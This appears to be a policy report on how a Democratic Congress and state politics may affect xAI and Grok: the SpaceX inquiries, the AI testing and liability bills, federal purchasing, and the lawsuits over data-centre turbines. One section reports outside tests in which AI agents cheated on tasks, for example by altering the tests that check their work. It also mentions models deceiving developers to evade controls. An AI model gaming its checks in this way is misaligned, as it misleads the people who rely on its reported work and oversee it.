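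SpaceX told Axios that it made no changes related to the November disruption, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026). Ukraine complained that terminals stopped working properly when they moved faster than 161 kilometres an hour (100 mph), a speed too low for drones chasing fast targets. Both claims may be true if the limit was already in place, and SpaceX's technical logs should show when it took effect.

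On 13 November, Shaheen and Coons asked SpaceX to preserve those logs, along with its contracts, its legal analyses and its communications with Trump, the White House and the Pentagon since 1 September. The request also covers what SpaceX told investors about who controlled the service, which could matter to regulators now that SpaceX is a public company. The senators asked for answers and written confirmation by 30 November, and said they needed the information to decide whether to change the law. That reason would help a later subpoena survive a court challenge.

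Republicans have supported part of this inquiry. On 15 October, Shaheen and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, led senators in asking the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators in Calling for Department of Defense Inspector General Investigation*, 2026). Both leave the Senate in January, but Coons will remain. He also wants to question Musk about his reported contacts with Vladimir Putin.

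Himes can pressure SpaceX more quickly by withholding support for its funding than by issuing a subpoena. On 20 November Himes (2026) wrote to Musk that SpaceX had given no substantive response to his staff's repeated requests for a briefing, and that its conduct "calls into question every contract the U.S. Government has with SpaceX". He added that until he got satisfactory answers, he would find it difficult to support authorising money for the satellite systems SpaceX is developing for the government to own. He can withhold that support without winning a contempt vote or asking Trump's Justice Department to prosecute anyone. If Congress cut the funding, SpaceX would have less to spend on xAI.

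## Laws and federal purchases that would affect Grok

Democrats want outside experts to test advanced AI models such as Grok, and want to make it easier to sue the companies that build them. President Trump can veto any such law until he leaves office in January 2029, and Democrats can't override a veto without Republican votes. They have a better chance of adding these measures to the defence and spending bills that Congress must pass every year, which they could also use to limit what federal agencies buy from xAI.

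### Bills on testing and liability

Three days after the election, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, a leading Democratic voice on AI, would push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. She also wants a law clarifying that companies are responsible when their AI systems act harmfully. Most of the proposals Democrats can draw on already exist, and several have Republican sponsors.

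| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Require outside checks of the largest developers and let the government suspend dangerous models |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Dick Durbin (D), Josh Hawley (R) | Let people sue over defective AI systems as they can over other products |
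| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require an off switch that a person can operate |

All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers. Durbin did not run for re-election, so another Democrat will have to take over his.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy run the tests. A developer that released an advanced model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed for a vote in September, after swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites. They argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

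Democrats released two newer proposals on 7 October, neither with a bill number. A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that give the federal government a role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She is in line to chair the committee, so her principles are likely to shape what it considers.

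A liability law would probably cost xAI more than a testing law. The AI LEAD Act would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and individuals sue a developer over a faulty design or a failure to warn users. The complaints against Grok so far have been about sexual images of real people and antisemitic posts, which are closer to those claims than to the disasters the testing bills are meant to prevent.

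### What the FRONTIER Act would require of xAI

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the bills. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It applies to "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4 took about five times that many.

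The bill's heaviest duties fall on "very large" developers, and xAI would almost certainly be one. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines such developers as companies that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025 alone. Its AI segment had operating costs of about $9.6 billion that year (revenue of $3.2 billion plus a loss of $6.4 billion). Some of that went toward running X, but the bill also counts capital spending, which operating costs reflect only gradually.

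The bill may contain a loophole. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a parent company that owns its subsidiary directly. A committee would probably correct the wording.

| What xAI would have to do | When | Maximum civil penalty |
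|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Within a year of the law taking effect | $1 million a day |
| Pay an outside auditor to check that it follows the plan | Every year | $1 million a day |
| Let a licensed verifier assess whether its safeguards are good enough | At least every six months | $1 million a day |
| Report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department | Within 72 hours | $1 million a day |
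| Obey an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model | Immediately | $10 million a day |

The penalties apply to each violation. Anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could also get up to ten years in prison, according to *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by PRIA, a company that tracks legislation. The 72-hour limit was 15 days in an earlier proposal, according to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*.

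xAI would hire the verifier itself, much as companies hire their own financial auditors. The obvious danger is that a verifier goes easy on a client in order to keep it. The bill tries to prevent this by having a new Commerce Department official license verifiers and check their independence from the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. It could see xAI's unredacted records at any time, and xAI would have 14 days to respond to its findings, according to PRIA. The full assessments would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would see much less than the government.

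The duty to report incidents would replace a system in which companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. In October, Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats asked SpaceX and four other companies to list cases in which their AI tools had done things their designers did not intend, Claims Journal reported. SpaceX was free to ignore the request, which may be the one for "AI safety records" that Basu mentioned.

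A fine of $1 million a day for one continuing violation would be small for xAI, given that SpaceX's AI segment lost about $17.5 million a day in 2025. An emergency order would hurt far more because it could take Grok out of use altogether. The first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the government could renew the final order only with a new finding of danger.

The commerce secretary, who will be a Trump appointee until 2029, would issue those orders. State attorneys general who opted into the scheme could sue over the other violations, so Democratic attorneys general could seek fines against xAI even if Trump's Justice Department did nothing.

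The bill covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A Grok update that produced antisemitic posts would not qualify, and neither would sexual deepfakes, however many people they harmed.

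ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does provide a confidential channel for reporting safety incidents, but an employee might know that xAI was breaking its own safety plan long before any incident happened. ARI's other main objection is to the bill's effect on state law.

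### Pre-emption and Anthropic's rival draft

AI companies want federal law to override, or pre-empt, state law so that they can follow one set of rules. Many safety advocates fear that weak federal rules would replace stronger state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's "big, beautiful bill". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) shows that the industry was still arguing for pre-emption in late November, after defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut.

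The FRONTIER Act's version is fairly narrow. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. The result would be a ceiling on state rules in those areas, although PRIA calls it a "national floor". The clause targets safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate how people use AI and decide what their own agencies buy. The bill would therefore give xAI little protection from state lawsuits over Grok's images.

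Anthropic, the maker of Claude, circulated a rival bill privately until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, so a developer could more easily choose a friendly or inexperienced one. The government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so Grok would stay available while xAI and the government argued the case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could block a model first, and the developer would then have to challenge the order.

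Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so it is not yet clear how the draft's pre-emption clause will compare with the FRONTIER Act's.

A third approach came from Senate negotiators in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. It too would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty of care could apply to more of Grok's known problems than rules about catastrophes do, depending on which harms it covered.

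### Musk and the charge of regulatory capture

Musk has often supported slowing AI down or regulating it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he founded xAI that year. In 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill that most of the industry opposed and the governor vetoed. In September 2026 he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow development of the most advanced AI.

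In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei detailed his proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Established companies can pay lawyers and auditors and withstand long waits, while a new competitor might not be able to. Sacks's charge is stronger against a licensing scheme written by one of the companies it would govern than against the FRONTIER Act, which leaves out small developers and puts its heaviest duties on the companies that spend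 the most.

xAI could gain or lose from a slowdown. If waiting periods held back the leading companies, xAI might have time to catch up, but it would have to obey the same rules, and an evaluator inside the company could find problems that are now private. Musk's support for the September call does not commit xAI to any of this. He also spent heavily to keep a Republican majority in the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson had warned against rules that would "smother American innovation".

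### What outside tests have found

Some outside testing happens without a law requiring it. In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It put AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, through 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. Cheating generally means getting credit for a task without doing it as instructed. For example, an agent told to fix a faulty program might change the test that checks the program.

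| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In 1,000 runs, Grok 4.7 would cheat about 509 times and GPT-6.2 Astra about eight. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but these rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and Grok might cheat much less in ordinary use. They also describe individual models, not companies. Google made both the worst model and one of the better ones, so another version of Grok could score very differently.

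xAI would not have to report this result under the FRONTIER Act. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts as a critical safety incident only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A licensed verifier could still ask xAI whether its own tests had found the same behaviour and what the company did about it before release. Gray Swan can test what xAI sells, but it has no right to see the company's internal records.

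### The votes needed to pass a law

The table shows how many Republican votes Democrats would need to end debate in the Senate (60 votes) and to override a veto (two-thirds of each chamber). The counts assume that every member votes and every Democrat votes in favour.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
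| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | at least 260 | up to 30 |

The House figure falls to 28 if Democrats win both runoffs in Louisiana.

Four Republican votes in the Senate may not be hard to find, since Hawley has already helped write two of the bills. Eleven would be a quarter of the Republicans in the new Senate. In the House, Moran and the three Republicans behind the FRONTIER Act would be four of the 30 votes, if all of them are still in the House in January.

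Democrats could abolish the Senate's 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but that would not help them override a veto. The new Congress ends on 3 January 2029 and Trump's term ends on 20 January, so he will be president throughout that Congress. In September he called the danger of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

A stand-alone law could still pass after a crisis. Solender points out that Congress has recently passed large bipartisan bills mostly in those circumstances. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that the "probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". Most voters already want new rules for AI, according to an October Reuters poll.

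### Must-pass bills

Mills also said that Democrats could try to put AI rules into bills that Congress has to pass each year. Trump can easily veto a bill about AI testing, but it is much harder for him to veto the annual defence bill, or the spending bills that keep the government open, over one clause on AI. Republicans who would never vote for an AI law on its own may also accept a clause in exchange for something they want.

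Trump might still veto the annual defence bill. He did so in December 2020, partly because the bill did not repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him within days, the only override of his ten first-term vetoes. Republicans who rarely opposed him were willing to do so over the defence budget.

Lawmakers were already using this route before the election. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed an amendment on AI security risks to the 2027 defence bill, S. 4784, according to the Congressional Record. Lawmakers have also used the bill to pursue limits on chip exports, according to Hendrix and Jackson. Proposing an amendment achieves little by itself, since senators file hundreds to each defence bill and most never get a vote.

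Democrats will have to wait for their best opportunity, the defence bill for the 2028 fiscal year, which will be the first they write from the start. That fiscal year begins in October 2027, and defence bills usually pass in December. Democrats will also have to leave out anything that would lose more votes than it gained. A requirement that the Pentagon test the AI it buys clearly belongs in a defence bill, but a general right to sue AI companies does not, and party leaders would probably drop it during negotiations.

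### What the government buys from xAI

xAI's main known federal agreement dates from July 2025. The Pentagon chose it together with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to develop AI for national security work, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. That is a ceiling, and the Pentagon may pay xAI less.

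*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept had obtained by suing. The four companies agreed to exchange information with the military and build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to combat. The AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks are based on these prototypes. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, was struck by how closely company engineers were working with the military on surveillance and targeting. Her criticism applied to all four companies.

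The Pentagon's use of Grok grew after a contract dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the software for any lawful purpose, and early in 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to stop using Anthropic's models. By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that users of Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system, had found Grok "way faster" than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Michael was defending his own decision, and a faster model isn't necessarily more accurate.

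On 31 August Grok also joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Grok is cleared for sensitive but not classified information, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. She identifies the supplier as Starshield AI, which is named after SpaceX's military satellite service.

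Civilian agencies can buy Grok under a September 2025 agreement with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government. xAI charges each agency 42 cents for 18 months. It earns practically nothing from this but gets a chance to turn federal workers into regular users. Under the announced terms, the agreement ends in March 2027, so the Trump administration will have to decide whether to renew it just as Democratic-led congressional committees are starting work.

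Objections to these agreements began well before the election. Besides the letters Democrats sent to the Pentagon, Public Citizen and other campaign groups asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal agencies. They argued that Grok did not meet the administration's own requirement that AI the government buys be truthful and politically neutral.

### How Congress could restrict Grok

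Congress can restrict federal purchases most simply by adding a sentence to a spending bill that forbids agencies to use the money for a particular purpose, such as buying Grok. Such a ban normally lasts one year, so Congress has to renew it. The defence bill can impose a permanent ban or set conditions, such as independent testing before a model goes onto a classified network. Congress can also hold back part of an office's budget until the office delivers a report, which might be the easiest way to get the Pentagon's own assessments of Grok.

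Congress has banned named suppliers before. The 2018 defence bill barred federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, and the following year's bill restricted equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. Both companies argued that Congress had punished them without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. Courts rejected their claims because the bans were meant to protect government networks. A ban on Grok by name would be harder to defend if Democrats had spent months promising to punish its owner. A testing requirement for every supplier would avoid most of that problem, and judging by Gray Swan's results, it could still affect Grok 4.7 more than most of its rivals.

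The Pentagon could replace Grok fairly quickly. Michael said that relying on one company's model had been a mistake, and the department now has several to choose from. It moved most of its classified work off Anthropic's models in a few months, so it would struggle to argue that it needs xAI's. The Anthropic dispute also shows the risk of singling out a supplier without good evidence. A federal district judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless" in August, though a second case was still before an appeals court in September.

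Deadlock in Congress favours xAI. When members can't agree on a spending bill, they usually pass a stopgap that continues existing programmes on their old terms and blocks most new ones. Democrats could therefore delay new federal work for xAI more easily than they could end its current agreements.

Losing those agreements would not hurt xAI much directly. Even if the Pentagon paid the full $200 million in a single year, the payment would equal about 6% of the AI segment's 2025 revenue. SpaceX's other government work is worth far more.

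### SpaceX's contracts and Musk's 5% claim

Musk's companies received at least $6.3 billion in government contracts during the four months he led DOGE and at least $10 billion more afterwards, NPR reported, citing the Democracy Defenders Fund, a legal advocacy group. Contracts like these pay out over several years, so the $16.3 billion total can't be compared directly with SpaceX's annual revenue. The dates alone do not show that Musk influenced any award, because SpaceX was already one of the government's main launch companies.

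Given those figures, Musk's prediction that federal work will fall below 5% of SpaceX's revenue within a year looks ambitious. Five percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion is $935 million. Musk said in June 2025 that NASA would pay SpaceX about $1.1 billion that year, which is nearly 6% of revenue without counting Pentagon payments. If the $16.3 billion in contracts went entirely to SpaceX and was paid evenly over ten years, SpaceX would need annual revenue of about $33 billion for those payments alone to fall below 5%.

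His prediction could come true if Starlink and the AI business grow fast enough, because the government's share of revenue would shrink even if the government paid SpaceX as much as before. But losing a billion dollars would still leave SpaceX with less to spend on xAI, whatever share of revenue it represented.

Musk's offer to cancel unwanted contracts means little, because the government wants most of them. During their quarrel in June 2025, Trump threatened to end Musk's contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the Dragon spacecraft, which carries NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk backed down within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them. Democrats would face the same problem if they tried to cancel the work, so they are more likely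 to put conditions on new contracts or fund competing suppliers.

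## Data centres and the change of government in Texas

The data centres where xAI trains and runs Grok are the part of its business most exposed to state and local politics. They need land, water and enormous amounts of electricity. Cities and counties control most land use, states regulate most power and water suppliers, and state agencies issue most air permits, even under federal pollution law. President Trump can veto a federal law that would hurt xAI, but that power doesn't extend to an air permit in Mississippi or a grid connection in Texas. xAI can hire engineers anywhere and order chips from abroad, but it can't move a finished data centre to a friendlier state.

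The midterms changed less for xAI's data centres than the Texas results suggest. The working ones are near Memphis, where the company's legal trouble began long before the election. In Texas, where Democrats take over the state government in January, xAI was still looking for sites in the summer.

### The Colossus sites

xAI has two large data centres running, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, cites an estimate of one gigawatt for their combined capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

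| Site | Where | Power supply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Memphis, Tennessee | Grid and gas turbines | Running; the county permitted its turbines in July 2025, and opponents appealed |
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, just north of the Mississippi border | Gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi | Running; a federal lawsuit over the gas plant is pending |
| Colossus 3 | Just south of Colossus 2 | Probably the Southaven plant | In planning as of April 2026 |
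| Texas | Several possible sites | Unknown | Exploratory |

The Information reported that by July xAI had looked at building new data centres in Texas and at converting warehouses there. A large site in the state could match or exceed the two in Memphis. Musk already has one data centre in Texas, at Tesla's Austin factory, but Tesla owns and operates it.

### The gas turbines near Memphis

Utilities can take years to connect a large data centre, so xAI brought in natural gas turbines to generate electricity on site. It first did this at Colossus 1, near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood of Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, says xAI ran those turbines without the permits it needed. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department permitted 15 of them, and xAI said the facility would be "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", according to an unofficial wiki,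 *Primary documents*. The NAACP appealed. The permit limits nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, over a rolling 12 months. A draft permit for a nearby public power plant used three-hour averages, which show short bursts of pollution that a yearly total can hide.

By then xAI was planning a bigger gas plant across the state line in Southaven. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the company's correspondence with the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality. On 25 July 2025 an xAI vice president, Brent Mayo, emailed the department about the plan. The department replied four days later that the turbines would not need permits, because it considered them mobile (each sat on a trailer) and temporary (each would stay for less than 12 months). Three turbines were on the site by 1 August, 18 by the end of October and 27 by early January.

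Together the 27 turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts, about half the estimated capacity of Colossus 1 and 2. The 14 smallest have selective catalytic reduction, which passes the exhaust over a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides. The other 13 supply 63% of the power and rely on water injection, a simpler control that cools the flame.

Under the Clean Air Act, a company must get a permit before it builds a "major" source of pollution, and must install the best available controls. A plant like this one counts as major if it could emit more than a threshold amount of any one pollutant. The table compares those thresholds with the NAACP's emissions estimates for the 27 turbines.

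| Pollutant | Potential emissions, tons a year | Threshold for a major source, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1,700 | 250 |
| Carbon monoxide | 580 | 250 |
| Fine particles | 180 | 250 |
| Formaldehyde | 19 | 10 |

These figures describe what the plant could emit, and actual emissions may be lower. But the estimate for nitrogen oxides is almost seven times the threshold, so the plant would still be a major source even if the NAACP had overestimated by a factor of six. The NAACP's lawyers say the number of turbines later rose to 59, and *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware) puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year.

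The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech, which owns the plant, on 14 April 2026. It argues that Mississippi's rules exempt vehicles and similar machines that pollute while moving, but not temporary equipment. Federal standards for gas turbines treat a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if mounted on a vehicle. The NAACP also points out that xAI put the turbines on concrete pads and gave some of them exhaust stacks about three storeys high, which suggests the company meant them to stay.

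xAI replied that it had relied on the state's advice. It also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue on its members' behalf and that the law allowing private citizens to enforce the Clean Air Act is unconstitutional, because only the executive branch can enforce federal law. Other companies have tried that argument, and the Supreme Court declined to hear two such cases in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

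Judge Debra M. Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case on 30 October, four days before the election. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she accepted the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that this did not bind the court. Under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted, she wrote, the plant is not a mobile source. She also found that people who sue over harm to themselves are not exercising the government's executive power.

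Her ruling removes xAI's main defence without finding the company liable. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so xAI can still dispute how many turbines it ran, when it ran them and how much they emitted. If it loses, the state's advice could reduce the penalty, because the Act requires courts to consider a company's good faith.

In mid-June, days after SpaceX went public, the Trump administration's Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit and have it dismissed. It argued that cutting off power to xAI would threaten national security because the military uses its AI, the Mississippi Free Press reported. A Defense Department official and Mississippi's Republican governor, Tate Reeves, supported the request. The department's position is awkward because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has itself ruled that such turbines need permits before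 they can run, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the two groups representing the NAACP.

On 19 October Judge Brown let the EPA's administrator join the case but held that the Clean Air Act gives the government no power to end it over the plaintiffs' objection. An appeals court had refused to pause the proceedings (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The government then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government does have that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). The government can block a private lawsuit under the Act by suing the polluter first and pursuing the case diligently, but it did not do so here.

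State regulators have mostly sided with xAI. On 10 March, before the NAACP sued, Mississippi permitted 41 permanent turbines at Southaven. The NAACP (2026) complained that the state had held the hearing on the day of a primary election, nearly three hours' drive from the people affected. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the state's permit board upheld the permit after a further two-day hearing on 9 and 10 November. Under Mississippi's rules, a permit doesn't excuse earlier violations, so the lawsuit over the unpermitted turbines continues.

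The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant, and an elementary school is a mile away. A nurse who rents a house nearby told the NAACP that she wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple who live more than five miles away said they invite relatives over less often because they worry about the air, which exceeded the federal ozone standard before the turbines arrived. Robert Tipton, a minister, told Earthjustice that he wants strict guidelines that xAI follows "to the T" (*The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*). Other residents have filed a proposed class action saying the noise has lowered the value of their homes, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. xAI and SpaceX answered that several of the claims rest on "flawed legal theories".

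The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $45 million. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum for a year would be about $1.2 billion, though judges seldom impose the maximum. An order to switch off the turbines could hurt xAI more, since Colossus 2 depends on the plant. The NAACP asked for a temporary order of that kind in May. The permit for 41 permanent turbines lets xAI replace the lost power, but only as it installs them.

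### The November referendums

Voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres on 3 November, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Basu reported that voters sided against data centres in 44 of 45 referendums. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a lower total, and *Mother Jones* counted nearly 40. The totals probably differ because some include more advisory questions or late results.

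Many of the measures banned building data centres or stopped planned projects. Others were only advisory. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters said the city council should not approve data centres for AI, but the council can legally ignore the result. In each of four townships elsewhere in Illinois, at least 74% of voters said no to similar questions (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). Voters worried about electricity bills, pollution, land use and local control.

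None of these measures binds an xAI site. A town's vote applies only in that town, and the ten states were California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. The incoming Democratic governors of Georgia and Ohio have also promised tougher restrictions, but neither state has a Colossus site.

The votes could still affect xAI indirectly. If developers give up on hostile towns, more of them will compete for land and power in places that still want data centres, and those places can demand more in return. Politicians elsewhere will also have noticed the margins. *Newsweek* found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats than members who opposed them. The difference may partly reflect party, since Republicans did badly almost everywhere, but it gives officials a reason to be wary of supporting data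 centres.

### Hinojosa's moratorium

Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" in Texas, lasting until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. She told a television station that it would apply to "any new permits", so data centres already operating could continue. The laws she wants would:

- make companies prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water because of a data centre;
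- end subsidies for data-centre companies;
- cancel a data centre's water contract if it threatens a community's supply;
- ban non-disclosure agreements and require skilled, licensed union labour;
- give residents a say in whether and how data centres come to their communities.

A new xAI site would probably need state approval, even in a converted warehouse, because it would have to draw power from the grid or generate its own. Large grid connections go through the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas. Gas turbines need air permits from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality.

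The outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, has already stopped many of these approvals. On 3 August he ordered an audit of every data-centre project waiting for a grid connection and paused approvals until it was finished. Developers and other large users had asked for 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is several times Texas's record demand, and developers will never build many of the projects. In September Abbott also told the environmental commission to issue no permits for data-centre projects that had not completed the audit.

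He had called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" less than a year earlier. His change of position followed public opinion. In an August poll by the University of Texas, 57% of registered voters opposed a data centre in their own community and 30% supported one. E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* reported a Fox News poll in which he led Hinojosa by only one point. She dismissed his pause, saying it "could be for one day", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Trump objected for the opposite reason, saying that refusing data centres would be a mistake because they could be "bigger than oil" for Texas.

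Hinojosa's record is less consistent than her campaign suggested. In 2023 she voted for a bill that would have extended a sales-tax exemption to more kinds of data-centre campus, according to The Daily Signal's *Texas Governor’s Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate*. The bill passed the Texas House but not the Senate.

### Whether she can do it alone

During the campaign, Hinojosa argued that a governor could use executive authority to pause projects until lawmakers act (*Hinojosa Calls for Data Center Moratorium Until Abbott Convenes Legislature*, 2026). Abbott's orders partly support her argument, since he stopped approvals without a new law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, went further in July, imposing the country's first statewide moratorium on new large data centres by executive order, according to Jones Day (2026). But a governor's powers depend on state law, and the governor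 of Texas has unusually weak control over state agencies.

Abbott was giving orders to commissioners he had appointed, and Hinojosa will inherit them. They serve staggered six-year terms, she can't simply dismiss them, and the state Senate has to confirm their replacements. If they refused to continue the pause, she would have little immediate power to make them.

The pause also needs a legal justification. Abbott tied his pause to audits, which will eventually end. Texas law sets deadlines for many permit decisions, and a developer that had met every requirement could sue if an agency refused to decide. Hinojosa could try declaring a disaster, which lets a Texas governor suspend some state rules for 30 days at a time, but a court might doubt that planned data centres qualify as a disaster.

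She can therefore probably keep approvals slow for several months, particularly if she leaves Abbott's orders in place and the commissioners cooperate. An open-ended ban would be much more legally secure if a law authorised it. The legislature meets from 12 January to 31 May 2027 and then not again until 2029, unless she calls a special session. Some Republicans may support parts of her plan, because Abbott himself recommended new rules in June (Martinez, 2026, *Texas Governor Recommends Sweeping Data Center Regulation*). He has also said that data centres should supply their own power and lose their tax break.

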